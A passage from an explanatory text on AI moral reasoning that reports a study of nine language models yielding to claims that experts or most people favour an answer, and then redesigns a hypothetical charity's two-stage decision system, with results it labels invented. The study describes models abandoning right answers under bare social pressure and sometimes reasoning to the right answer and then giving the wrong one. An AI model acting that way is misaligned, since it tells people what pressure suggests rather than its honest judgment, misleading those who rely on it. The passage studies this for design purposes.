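These models are now old, and training has reduced the problem, though it is less clear whether it has done so for moral questions. Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, told nine models that experts or most people favored a particular answer, without giving any reason. This sometimes pushed a model toward the benchmark's answer and sometimes away from it. The table shows how often the models gave way to the strongest wording.

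| Questions and instructions | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers abandoned |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | 40.2% | 31.8% |
| Moral | 36.8% | 37.1% |
| Moral, with a chain of thought | 51.0% | 50.7% |
| Moral, told to judge independently | 17.2% | 16.3% |

On factual questions, the models followed good advice somewhat more often than bad. On moral questions, they followed both equally often. Reasoning before answering made them follow both good and bad advice more often, while an instruction to ignore other people's opinions made them follow both less often. Kim and Flanigan also classified chains of thought in which a model had abandoned a right moral answer. In 82% of them, the suggested answer had shaped the reasoning. In 16%, the model reasoned its way to the right answer and then gave the wrong one.

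The equal rates are weaker evidence than they look, because before any pressure the models agreed with the benchmark on only 50.3% of the moral questions, about the same as guessing between two options. A model that can't identify the benchmark's answer can't distinguish helpful pressure from misleading pressure on any subject. Three of the nine models also showed no factual advantage. The answers given with more than 90% confidence are better evidence that moral answers give way easily. Among these, misleading pressure overturned 41% of the right moral answers and 19% of the right factual ones. None of the nine models dates from late 2026.

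A designer should separate objections that contain information from those that only express disapproval. "The donor has written to say she agrees" should be able to change the verdict, while "Most of the board disagrees" should at most prompt a search for the board's reasons.

### The charity's system redesigned

Suppose the designers hide the first verdict from the slow stage and also gather outside information. The fast stage still returns "not permissible" with 80% confidence, which triggers the slow stage, but the slow stage starts with only the director's request. It writes open questions about the gift, the donor and the families. Staff who haven't seen the verdict answer them by reading the gift agreement and calling the people concerned. The slow stage applies its principles to the answers and reaches its own verdict. A final step, similar to the comparison step that worked best for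 the biographies, compares both verdicts with the recorded answers and decides.

The director then runs the counterfactual test on 100 requests, testing each with both starting verdicts at the same confidence, and with and without a letter from the donor allowing emergency use. The table shows invented results for the share of requests that each design classifies as permissible.

| Donor's letter | First verdict | Old design | New design |
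|---|---|---|---|
| None | Not permissible | 25% | 12% |
| None | Permissible | 65% | 18% |
| Allows emergency use | Not permissible | 35% | 86% |
| Allows emergency use | Permissible | 75% | 92% |

Switching the first verdict moves the result by 40 percentage points in the old design and 6 in the new one, so D falls from 0.4 to 0.06. Adding the letter, which ought to affect the result, moves it by 10 points in the old design and 74 in the new one.

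The director needs both comparisons. Without the final step, the first verdict would never reach the slow stage, so D would be zero apart from random variation, however badly the slow stage reasoned. A third comparison would replace the letter with a note saying only that most of the board favors housing. If the note changed verdicts nearly as much as the letter did, the designers would have made the slow stage comply with the board instead of rationalizing the first verdict.

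None of these comparisons would reveal an error that both stages share. If both learned from judgments that gave too little weight to people without shelter, both could reach "not permissible" from either starting point. The staff would be more likely to discover such an error by phoning the families than by running the system again.
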